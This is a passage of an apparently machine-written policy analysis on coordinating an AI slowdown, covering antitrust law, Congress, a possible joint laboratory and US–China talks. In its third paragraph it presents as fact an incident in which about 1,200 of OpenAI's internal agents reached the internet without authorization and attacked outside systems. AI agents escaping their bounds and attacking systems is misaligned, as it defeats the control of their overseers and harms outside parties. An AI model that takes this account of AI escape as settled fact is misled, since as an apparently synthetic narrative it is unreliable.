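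Pachocki's proposal avoids some of the legal risk because each company would adopt the limits individually, but this gives no company any assurance that the others will hold back. Brundage's plan to pool chips, researchers and secret methods carries much more legal risk, because competitors would combine their main business.

Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a slowdown organized by companies, but a fairly small one to a consortium created by statute, where governments have already decided to impose a ban. If Congress prohibits training above a limit, a company that stays below it is obeying the law rather than conspiring with its rivals. The Defense Production Act also lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims.

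### What might change these positions

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, though the White House may resist. A bill requiring audits would need the president's signature and, in practice, usually 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. A treaty creating a consortium would be harder still to pass because it would need two thirds of the Senate. The change of majority therefore makes American inspection somewhat more likely, but does little to improve the chances of a joint laboratory.

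A serious accident could have a larger effect. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents reached the internet without authorization and attacked outside systems. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, at what it called "a real competitive cost", and Amodei gave the incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. The White House responded with an accord on self-policing. One incident is very weak evidence, but this one moved the companies towards limits and evaluators rather than towards pooling their work. A worse accident might lead governments to build AI together, or it might lead each government to take over its own country's AI companies.

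Faster progress could also make governments either more or less willing to take part. In their September paper, Pachocki, Clark and others cite tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. A government that believed these extrapolations might want a ban sooner, or might continue its own development because it thought it was too risky to come second.

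Nobody has a good record of predicting how leaders' positions on AI will change. Amodei writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, but he now wants to do it. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails, but he agreed to some in November. Actions that cost money are probably better evidence than speeches, and by that standard a few companies will accept short delays. Faisal reports that Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training for its next models by at least six weeks. Governments have spent money on joint AI research, but not on a joint developer tied to a ban on national development.

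Trump and Xi planned a fourth meeting before the end of 2026, at a summit in the United States. If they agreed there to let each other's inspectors into a few data centres, that would be much stronger evidence than another statement about guardrails that both governments are willing to accept a ban.
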